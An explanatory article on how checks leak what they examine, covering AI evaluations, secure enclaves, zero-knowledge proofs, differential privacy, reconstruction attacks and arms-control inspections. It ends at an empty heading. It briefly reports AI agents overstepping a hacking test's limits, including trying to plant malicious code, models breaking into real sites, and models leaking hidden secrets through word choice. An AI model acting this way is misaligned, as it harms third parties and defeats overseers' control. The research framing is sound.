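# How audits, scans and evaluations can leak the secrets they examine

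## How checking something can expose it

An outsider checking a computer program, an AI model or a weapons site usually needs access to something the owner keeps secret, and that access can expose the secret. Leakage here means anything a check reveals beyond the answer it was meant to provide.

Testing an AI model can expose either the model or the test questions. Suppose a company has trained a language model and keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own servers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An outside evaluator has written several hundred questions to find out whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The evaluator keeps them unpublished because a company that had them could train the model to refuse exactly those questions. To run the test, the questions and the weights have to be on the same computer. The company can read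 the questions if it controls that computer, and the evaluator can copy the weights if the evaluator controls it.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that high-stakes outside testing has historically meant risking exposure of either the test questions or the model. In practice, evaluators usually risk exposing the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators commonly reach a company's model over the internet, through an interface that the company runs and can record. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a test secret.

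### The two roles

The verifier carries out the check, and the checked party owns what is examined. Both may have secrets to protect, which vary with the kind of check.

| Check | Verifier | Checked party | What the checked party may hide | What the verifier may hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or code scan | Scanning service | Company that submits the file | Source code, documents, passwords | Detection rules |
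| Weapons inspection | Another state or an international body | State that owns the site | Weapon designs, layout of the facility | What its intelligence services already know |
| AI model evaluation | Outside evaluator | Company that built the model | Weights, training data, details of safeguards | Test questions, scoring methods, classified knowledge |
| Inspection of an AI data center | Rival state or treaty body | Operator of the data center | Programs and data on the chips, facility details | Detection methods |

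An AI company has many secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues include the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and the training methods, both of which competitors could copy. Companies can also have less respectable motives for secrecy. A company may keep its training data closed to protect itself from copyright claims, or be vague about which version of a model it submitted because the version that does best in a safety test is not always the one customers prefer.

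Evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions. The usual comparison is Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which some cars contained software that recognized an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, all of which matched the published test procedure. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen needed such detailed knowledge of the procedure to write such precise software. An AI company would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

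The two sides' needs conflict over supervision. A company that gives an outsider unusual access wants to know that the outsider is staying within the agreed limits and keeping good security. The easiest way to check is to watch the outsider work, but this also lets the company see the outsider's questions.

There is a case for letting a company see how evaluators test its model. After the evaluator METR, then called ARC, audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that collaboration has this value, but argue that a company could provide much of the same help by giving evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, though the evaluators would spend some effort rediscovering what the company already knows.

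How much of a model a check exposes depends partly on the verifier's level of access. With black-box access, the verifier sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and white-box access adds the rest, including the weights. Most outside evaluations today have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The research group EleutherAI considers this a severe restriction on what outsiders can find out. Deeper access allows stronger tests but also exposes more of the model to the verifier.

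### Five routes by which a check leaks

The verifier may keep or share what it receives without breaking any promise. VirusTotal is a website that runs submitted files past dozens of antivirus products. VirusTotal's *How it works* warns that the site may share the contents of submitted files with paying customers, who use them to study new threats. This helps security research, but it can also expose the contents of a private file, such as a contract, to those customers.

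An attacker may compromise the verifier and steal the secrets it can reach. Trivy is a free program that searches software for known security flaws, and many companies run it automatically with access to their passwords and cloud keys. In March 2026 an attacker published corrupted versions. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how malicious code in Trivy's automation scripts collected those credentials before running the genuine scan, so users saw the output they expected.

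The result of a check can reveal the information being checked. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) demonstrates this with a contest to classify 512 medical images into three categories. The contest website hid the correct answers and gave each entry a single score measuring how far its guesses were from them. Whitehill worked in batches of at most six images, choosing guesses so that each possible combination of correct answers for the batch would produce a different score. Images not yet solved received neutral guesses, so the score identified the answers for the current batch. Whitehill recovered all 512 answers with fewer than 100 entries and without analyzing the images.

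The contents of a test may reach the party being tested. When test questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems, or the original solutions to them. SWE-bench Verified was public, so the models' developers could have collected it from the open web. The main risk to a private test comes from running it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore keep a "semi-private" set for testing companies' models and, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, did not run OpenAI's o3 on the fully hidden set.

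Finally, testing may expose people outside it. OpenAI (2026) described a hacking exercise in which the testing firm Irregular gave its fictional target the same name as a real website. A set-up error left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site. A company's internal tests carry the same risk. OpenAI also disclosed that models it was testing had compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

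### Three kinds of protection

Rules and contracts are the oldest protection. A company can promise not to log an evaluator's questions, and an evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement, work in a locked room, or assign the job to a "clean team" of staff who see the confidential material and stay out of competitive decisions. VirusTotal sells a private service that does not share files with third parties, but it warns in *Private Scanning* that this protection lapses if someone also uploads the same file the ordinary way. These arrangements tend to be slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists long legal agreements, secure premises and limits on the questions researchers may ask as the usual conditions of access. The larger weakness is that the other side has to trust the promise. Some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues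 found it unclear whether outside evaluators get it, or whether anyone could verify that a company was honoring it.

Protected hardware reduces the need for that trust. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of the processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. Trask and colleagues explain that each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh encryption key, uses it for everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

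Encryption alone would not be enough, because a user also needs to know which program is running inside. Attestation provides this information using hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives, in practice, a different one. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer's certificate lets anyone check the signature. Before sending anything, a user checks the signature, makes sure that the signed results are fresh, and compares the hashes with those of the expected program.

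In a double-blind evaluation, a company sends in its model's weights and an evaluator sends in its questions, and each gets back only the result they agreed on. Google DeepMind took part in one with a Gemini model in 2026.

Attestation only identifies the software. An enclave will run a program that copies every secret out as readily as any other, so each party has to inspect the code or rely on someone who has. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, from the chip's circuits to the application, and a flaw in any layer can undo that protection. Trask and colleagues argue that if the software inside an enclave is sound, the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. Their argument depends on the chip's secret numbers staying secret.

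Cryptography aims to reduce the need for trust further, and its simplest tool is the hash. Inventive HQ's *VirusTotal Hash Check vs. File Upload* explains that a user with a suspicious file can calculate its hash on their own computer and send VirusTotal only the hash. The file stays private, but VirusTotal can return a result only if someone has already submitted an identical file.

A commitment uses a hash to let others check later that a secret has not changed. An evaluator can combine its questions with a long random number, publish the hash of the result, and run the test months later. When the evaluator reveals the questions and the number, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions are the same. Without the random number, an outsider who guessed the questions could check the guess against the published hash.

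A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a person has a red ball and a green ball, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the owner could only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red. Cryptographers have defined exactly what it means to reveal nothing else, and have proved limits to the idea.

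Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They could put both amounts into an enclave, as Trask and colleagues describe. Cryptographic methods need no special chip. The millionaires' computers exchange scrambled messages that reveal only who is richer. These methods require much more computation, which becomes a serious obstacle with a large AI model.

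Even perfect secure computation reveals the answer. If two millionaires use it to find out who is richer, and the richer one has ten million, he learns that the other has less than ten million. If they repeat the comparison and one of them enters a different invented figure each time, every answer narrows the possible range of the other's wealth, much as Whitehill's scores did. The only remedy is again a rule, one that limits how many questions each side may ask and how precise the answers are.

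### What the evidence can show

Evidence about leaks comes from incidents, experiments, trials and designs, which do not carry equal weight. Incidents involve real secrets and real damage, but the public hears only of those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so any count of known incidents is a minimum. The UK's AI Security Institute has been unusually open about one case. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents that went beyond the limits of a hacking test in 10 of 122 runs, at one point trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and discovered this because its general security monitoring picked up odd network traffic. It is now reviewing earlier tests for similar behavior that it may have missed.

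Experiments such as Whitehill's show that a leak is possible and how much effort it takes under conditions the experimenter chose. They don't show how often people exploit such leaks outside experiments. In the contest Whitehill attacked, the organizers based the final ranking on a larger set of images, and the entry with the perfect score fell to 225th place.

Trials show whether organizations can use a protection at all. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a joint evaluation that the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute ran inside an enclave in 2024. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The session lasted 28 minutes, and people spent all but about one of them agreeing what to run. The trial is useful as a measurement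 of the procedure, but it is no evidence that the protection would withstand an attack, because it didn't include one and the enclave held nothing worth stealing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that could assure each side of an evaluation that the other learns only the final result. Even a sound design of this kind can fail once someone builds it, because of a faulty chip or a careless operator.

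The parties to a confidential check also rarely publicize its failures, since both have reputations to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that even the terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators are mostly undisclosed. Often neither party knows that a secret has leaked. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and an evaluator whose questions ended up in a company's training data may see only a surprisingly good score.

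## What any check must reveal: results from cryptography and information theory

In the ball game, the color-blind friend learns only that the balls differ. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines this property precisely. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have produced the whole exchange alone.

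The ball game passes this test. Someone who already accepts that the balls differ can toss a coin twenty times, write "swapped" for heads and "left alone" for tails, and fill in the owner's correct reply each time. This invented record looks just like the record of a real game. The friend could learn just as much from it as from the real one, so the owner's replies revealed nothing beyond the fact that the balls differ. The real game convinces the friend only because the friend made the swaps out of the owner's sight. A stranger who reads the record has no reason to believe it, since the two players could have made it up.

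Cryptographers call the procedure that invents such records a simulator. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives either a real record or a simulated one and must tell which it is. In the strictest version of the definition, both kinds of record occur with exactly the same probabilities, so the judge can only guess. The most general version requires only that a judge with a realistic amount of computing time does almost no better than guessing. Proofs of this weaker kind usually assume that some mathematical problem, such as breaking a code, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

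The definition also covers verifiers who cheat. An early example uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit. Some numbers are squares in this arithmetic and others are not, and for a large limit nobody knows a fast way to tell them apart without the limit's prime factors. In a simple proof, the verifier sends a series of numbers and the prover says which are squares. An honest verifier already knows the answers because it constructed the numbers. But a dishonest verifier can include a number it didn't construct, such as 42, and learn whether it is a square, which it may have had no way to compute. The three cryptographers therefore designed a more careful proof. A similar risk arises whenever a verifier chooses the inputs and receives truthful answers.

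The definition of zero knowledge can also allow the verifier to start with outside knowledge, including records of earlier proofs. Under that definition, repeating a zero-knowledge proof many times provably still reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, there is a zero-knowledge proof for every statement that a computer can check quickly when given the right evidence. For example, a computer can quickly check that a sudoku has a solution when given the completed grid. In principle, these statements include the claim that a particular secret model produced a particular answer, but such proofs for large language models still take thousands of times longer than running the model.

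Some checks depend on evidence from outside the computer, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such checks. Their example is a company that wants to convince a business partner that it has found a useful drug molecule without disclosing the structure.

Suppose that the results of every laboratory test on every possible molecule are random and independent, and that the company claims some molecule passes every test. A cheat who has no such molecule could pick one at random and behave exactly as an honest company would if that molecule had passed. The partner can catch the cheat only by testing that molecule, and must know its structure to order the test. So any procedure that reliably catches cheats will also show the partner an honest company's molecule.

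The proof holds even if both sides can compute for much longer than the check takes. It leaves open whether particular checks with less random results could do better. As a remedy, Chiesa and colleagues propose that the laboratory digitally sign each result, so that the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed passes for some molecule. The laboratory still sees the structure, and the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

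### Counting what the answer gives away

Secure computation is defined in a similar way. Cryptographers compare a protocol with an ideal arrangement in which everyone gives their input to a trusted third party, who computes the agreed result and returns only that. The protocol is secure if no participant can do more harm in it than in the ideal arrangement.

The ideal arrangement still releases the result, as the example of the two millionaires showed. The stranger also cannot detect lies. If two people ask for the average of their salaries, one can enter a false figure and still work out the other's real salary, while the other works out a wrong one. A check on secret data therefore needs separate assurance that the data are genuine, such as a signature from whoever measured them.

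In information theory, a yes/no answer reveals at most one bit, enough to distinguish two possibilities. Each further answer doubles the number of possibilities that can be told apart, so ten answers can single out one of 1,024 values (2¹⁰).

Suppose a verifier knows only that a company used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations to train a model. The verifier may ask whether training compute was above X, and may choose a new X after each answer. The verifier can divide the range into 1,024 steps, each about 0.7 percent above the last, and ask about the middle of the remaining range each time. The first answer leaves 512 possible steps, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Ten answers that each sound harmless therefore reveal the company's training compute to within one percent.

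Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this. If the rules set a single X, asking again about the same training run reveals nothing new. A verifier who had to choose all the thresholds before hearing any answers would need 1,023 of them to be sure of finding the right step.

A score on a 1,000-question test can take 1,001 values, so it carries just under 10 bits. A list of which questions the model got right carries up to 1,000 bits. The contest Whitehill attacked released only scores, but each batch of six images had 729 possible combinations of labels, so one score could carry about 9.5 bits. The labels for all 512 images held about 811 bits. At six images per entry, Whitehill needed at least 86 entries, and used fewer than 100.

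The same arithmetic applies to a cap on how much data may leave a building. If a facility limits outgoing data to 1,000 bytes per second, copying out one terabyte of model weights takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, while smaller secrets take proportionally less time.

| Secret | Size | Time to send at 1,000 bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
| 500 test questions of 400 characters each | 200,000 bytes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
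| Source code | 10 million bytes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 trillion bytes | About 32 years |

Output limits thus protect large secrets far better than small ones. In an AI evaluation, they can make stealing a model's weights very slow while doing almost nothing to protect the evaluator's questions. The time estimate for the weights applies only if the thief needs a full copy. A thief who could compress them to a tenth of their size would need about three years.

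The cap also has to cover legitimate traffic, because a sender can hide a message inside ordinary-looking data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that this works even when someone monitors all outgoing data.

Written reports need particular care because a page of text can carry thousands of bits. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested seven language models by giving them a secret word and telling them to hide it while writing stories. The word never appeared, but all seven models leaked information about it through choices such as setting and imagery, often clearly enough for a reader to guess it. Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word did not stop the leaks, because the avoidance left its own pattern.

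Asking a model for its secret is a poor test for this kind of leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, yet programs that analyzed the models' other outputs detected information about it. When an AI system examines confidential material, limiting its output to "pass" or "fail" is therefore much safer than letting it write an explanation, though a bare verdict is harder to question.

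### How small leaks add up

Two answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X carry it. The difference between the two answers shows whether X carries the trait. Similarly, a company could learn how its model scored on a particular question in a confidential test if it obtained the model's total score with and without that question.

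The database's owner could try to refuse such pairs of questions. But a refusal can itself reveal information, and Dwork and Roth note that if the questions can be complex enough, there may be no procedure that always recognizes a dangerous pair.

Differential privacy takes another approach and adds random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, M a method that produces noisy answers, and S any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

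Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, the right-hand multiplier is about 1.105, so including someone's record can make any answer at most about 10.5 percent more likely. An observer who sees the answer learns very little about whether that person was in the database or what their record contained.

Privacy losses add up because the probabilities of two answers with independent noise multiply, so their limits, e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Fifty answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 5, which allows a combined result to be up to 148 times more likely with one person's record than without it. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, each noisy answer adds to the total loss. An owner who wants a fixed limit has to set a total budget and stop answering once it runs out.

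Differential privacy makes published results less accurate. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish how many of 1,000 questions a model answered correctly while hiding the result on any single question. Changing one result changes the count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 answers when ε is 0.1. If the pass mark is 900, a model that scored 905 will fail about 30 percent of the time, while a model that scored 950 will fail about once in 300 tests. The noise matters most in close cases, which are also the most likely to be disputed. Repeating the test and averaging the results would reduce the error but increase the total privacy loss. To publish ten results with the same total loss, the evaluator would need to add ten times as much noise to each.

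Adding noise is also unsuitable when the secret is the fact that the check is supposed to establish. If the secret is whether one training run crossed a legal threshold, a yes/no answer under differential privacy with ε at 0.1 can be right at most about 52.5 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Differential privacy is suited to checks that need only the overall pattern across many records, because the noise can hide any one record while preserving that pattern.

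Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that adding a little noise to answers, without a formal privacy budget, can leave data badly exposed. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database in which every person has one secret bit, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the disease. Suppose there are 1,000 people and every answer may be wrong by up to 50. If the attacker asks about every possible group, any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within that error will be correct for at least 800 people.

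To prove this, suppose a list is wrong about more than 200 people. Then more than 100 of the mistakes go the same way. Say these are people who have the disease but are listed as healthy. The attacker asked how many people in exactly that group have the disease. The true count is above 100, while the list implies zero, and no single answer can be within 50 of both. The attacker would therefore have rejected the list.

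Asking about every possible group among 1,000 people would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, too many to ask. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, in which the number of questions is roughly proportional to the number of people. It works when the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. Cohen and colleagues say some of them used attacks of this kind to reconstruct data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such reconstruction. The US Census Bureau ran a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for products from the 2020 census.

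Some sets of questions are less dangerous than others. An owner can achieve differential privacy with much less noise, for example, when the answers are counts of records above or below a threshold. Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy, however. An owner who answers from a random half of the records makes it impossible to reconstruct the other half, but may expose everyone in the half used for the answers.

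According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies already use differential privacy, but there are few standards for judging a vendor's claims about it. NIST published guidelines for evaluating such claims in 2025. To judge a claim that a product is "differentially private", a buyer needs to know the value of ε, what counts as one record, and how many answers the privacy budget covers.

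### How much of the trade-off is avoidable

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that the barriers to checking things while keeping them secret are "less fundamental than they often appear," although the results above could suggest that a society has to choose between the two. They use "structured transparency" to mean arranging who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without showing anyone what is inside.

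"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides the task of controlling how information flows into five parts. Input privacy means that whoever processes the information cannot read it, and output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards to the inputs. Input verification shows that the information came from a trusted source, and output verification shows that the processing was correct. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. For a letter, the envelope provides input privacy, leaving out sensitive details provides output privacy, the signature provides input verification, the wax seal provides output verification, and a safe whose combination only the recipient knows provides flow governance.

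Three problems make it hard to check information without exposing more than the check requires. Anyone who receives a copy of information can usually do anything with it. Information also comes in bundles, so a driver's license that proves someone's age also discloses their name and address. And if an overseer handles the information for everyone else, someone has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues believe that cryptography can largely solve the last two problems. A digital license could prove that its holder is over 18 and disclose nothing else, and an auditor could run an agreed test on accounts without seeing them. They accept that no technology can truly solve the copying problem.

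The claim is right about bundled information. Mathematically, a doorman doesn't need to see a customer's address to check their age, and older kinds of inspection usually expose far more than the fact they were meant to establish. But the doorman still learns that the customer is over 18. Technology can reduce a disclosure to the answer alone, and only restricting the questions can reduce it further. How much of the trade-off is avoidable therefore depends on how much the older check revealed beyond its result. Technology could greatly reduce what an inspector learns by walking through a data center, but it could do little where someone already receives only a test score.

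Privacy and verification can even support each other. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a company to run a language model on encrypted text and worries that the company will substitute a cheaper model. The customer hides in the text a few extra word fragments whose correct results are already known. Because the text is encrypted, the company can't tell which fragments are the test.

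In experiments with small Llama and Qwen models, honest runs differed from the expected results by at most 10.9 on the researchers' measure. The smallest difference for a tampered model was 471, after one step of additional training. However, a company that skips one fragment of a 100-fragment text containing three hidden tests will escape detection about 97 percent of the time, although it saves almost nothing. Pal and colleagues also assume that the model's weights are public, so their method protects only the customer's text.

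A long-running agreement between rival states is a harder case. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that recent work on "minimal disclosure" has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a state adversary. A series of narrow reports about computer use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, or store them until better AI can extract more. Measuring leakage one task at a time would not account for either possibility.

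Measuring leakage is difficult even for a single AI model. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained secrets into models and then tried each of 4,096 prompts to identify all those that made a model output its secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt did. Testing only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have found no leak in about 41 percent of those cases. When only one of the 4,096 prompts works, a random sample of that size has a one-in-sixteen chance of including it.

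Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt that causes it. To certify that there is none, a tester has to rule out every prompt, and there are far too many ordinary prompts to try one by one. Feng and Stiller proved that, in general, such certification belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. They found efficient methods for some restricted designs, such as models that process only short stretches of text before combining them in a single final step.

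## Why states refuse inspections: a bargaining model and the historical record

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money and each could let in the other's inspectors to prove that it was complying. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections themselves are a major reason states fail to agree on arms control. Fear that the other side will cheat does not fully explain the failures, because enough inspectors with enough access could catch almost any cheat. But an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off and uses a mathematical model to work out when it makes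 a deal impossible.

### The model

State B may secretly build new weapons, and state A wants to stop it. In each period, A can end the game by taking costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Otherwise, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms.

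When B is closed, A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and detects an investment with probability τc. When B is open, inspections or reports from B raise that probability to τo. A may miss an investment but never gets a false alarm. If the investment produces working weapons, A finds out at once.

A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

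| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now (less than 1) |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment produces the new weapons |
| τc | Chance that A detects an investment when B is closed |
| k | What one period of investment costs B |
| W | Value to B of a conflict once it has the new weapons |
| V | Value to B of what follows if the deal collapses |
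| S | What the two states together gain from keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus their cost. The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B at most S as a reward for compliance, and can withdraw it only after learning that B has cheated. A learns this if the investment succeeds, with probability λ, or if it fails and A detects it, with probability τc(1 − λ).

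A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The first has the same form, with τo in place of τc:

δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

However, S and V can now take different values. Let X be A's payoff from a conflict fought while B is open, in which A uses whatever the inspectors have learned. If X is more than A's payoff from letting the deal lapse, A will punish cheating by starting that conflict. V then becomes B's payoff from fighting while open, and S becomes whatever that conflict would destroy.

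The second condition is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

V₀ is B's value from a collapse when B is closed. The right-hand side is the total value the two states can divide, since the dispute is worth 1 per period. The left-hand side is the sum of what A could get by exploiting the inspections and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If that sum exceeds the total, no division of the dispute can satisfy both states.

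An invented example illustrates the conditions. Let δ be 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10, and let λ and k both be 0.1. If the deal collapses, A gets 7 and B gets 2, so S is 1. With new weapons, B would get 8 from a conflict, so W − V is 6 and the temptation to cheat is 0.44.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | S | Expected loss from cheating | Temptation | First condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
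| No inspections | 0.1 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.44 | Fails |
| Inspections that reveal only arming | 0.8 | 1 | 0.738 | 0.44 | Holds |
| Inspections that also raise A's value from conflict to 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.44 | Fails |

If inspections revealed only arming, they would support a deal here with any detection chance above about 0.43. In the last row, A would need a detection chance of about 0.98. More intrusive inspections might achieve that, but A would probably also learn more about B's defenses. Once X passes about 7.51, the second condition fails as well.

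The last row makes the simplifying assumption that inspections help A in a conflict without hurting B. If they also reduced what B would get, V would fall and the temptation to cheat would grow. With S still at 0.5, the deal would be even harder to keep.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, some level of inspection short of perfect detection always makes a deal possible, however much B would like to cheat. Their proof assumes periods so short that a single period's investment rarely succeeds, which gives A time to react. With the trade-off, A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn, so B may refuse inspections even if it does not intend to arm. Coe and Vaynman find much the same in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where they let both states arm and inspect each other.

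The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what else they would see. Inspectors could enforce a ban on making nuclear material by visiting a few large plants. To enforce a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

### From battleships to missiles

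Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections and needed none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers.

Inspectors could have checked air and land forces, as they had in defeated Germany. France wanted this, but Britain refused. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

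The CIA described the same trade-off in a 1951 report, which Coe and Vaynman quote. The agency observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections even though nothing else could assure Soviet compliance.

In early 1963, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet negotiators had argued earlier that mandatory inspections would amount to espionage. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere,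 under water and in space, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections.

Better satellites later made some inspections unnecessary. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles on each side, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept such inspections itself. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to the satellites, but also note that the Soviet Union had sufficient reason to refuse the 1964 freeze because it would have left them with fewer weapons than the United States.

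The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles included inspections. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. Officials joked that the Soviets could demand to visit the plant that made Froot Loops cereal.

The negotiators settled on a narrower form of inspection. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could check the second stage without anyone opening the canister. It was an early attempt to measure a weapon while disclosing as little as possible about it. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the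 treaty allowed.

The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about how much harm inspections would do. In a 1986 Politburo meeting, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that much of the military's secrecy protected the military from embarrassment rather than the country from attack. In other organizations that resist inspection, the people who say that secrecy is vital may likewise be the ones whom openness would embarrass.

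Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers another explanation, that states become more willing to try intrusive agreements when political upheaval makes them unsure whether an old enemy still intends to cheat. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and Ronald Reagan's troubles at home both created such doubt before the 1987 treaty. The two explanations are compatible, but a single success cannot show how much each contributed.

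Case studies like these show that officials took the trade-off seriously and sometimes gave it as their reason for refusing, but they cannot show how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose their settings to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, and estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they are not a random sample of failed negotiations.

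Private records are better evidence than public statements, because governments also use inspection proposals as propaganda. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

### When the inspector is a third party

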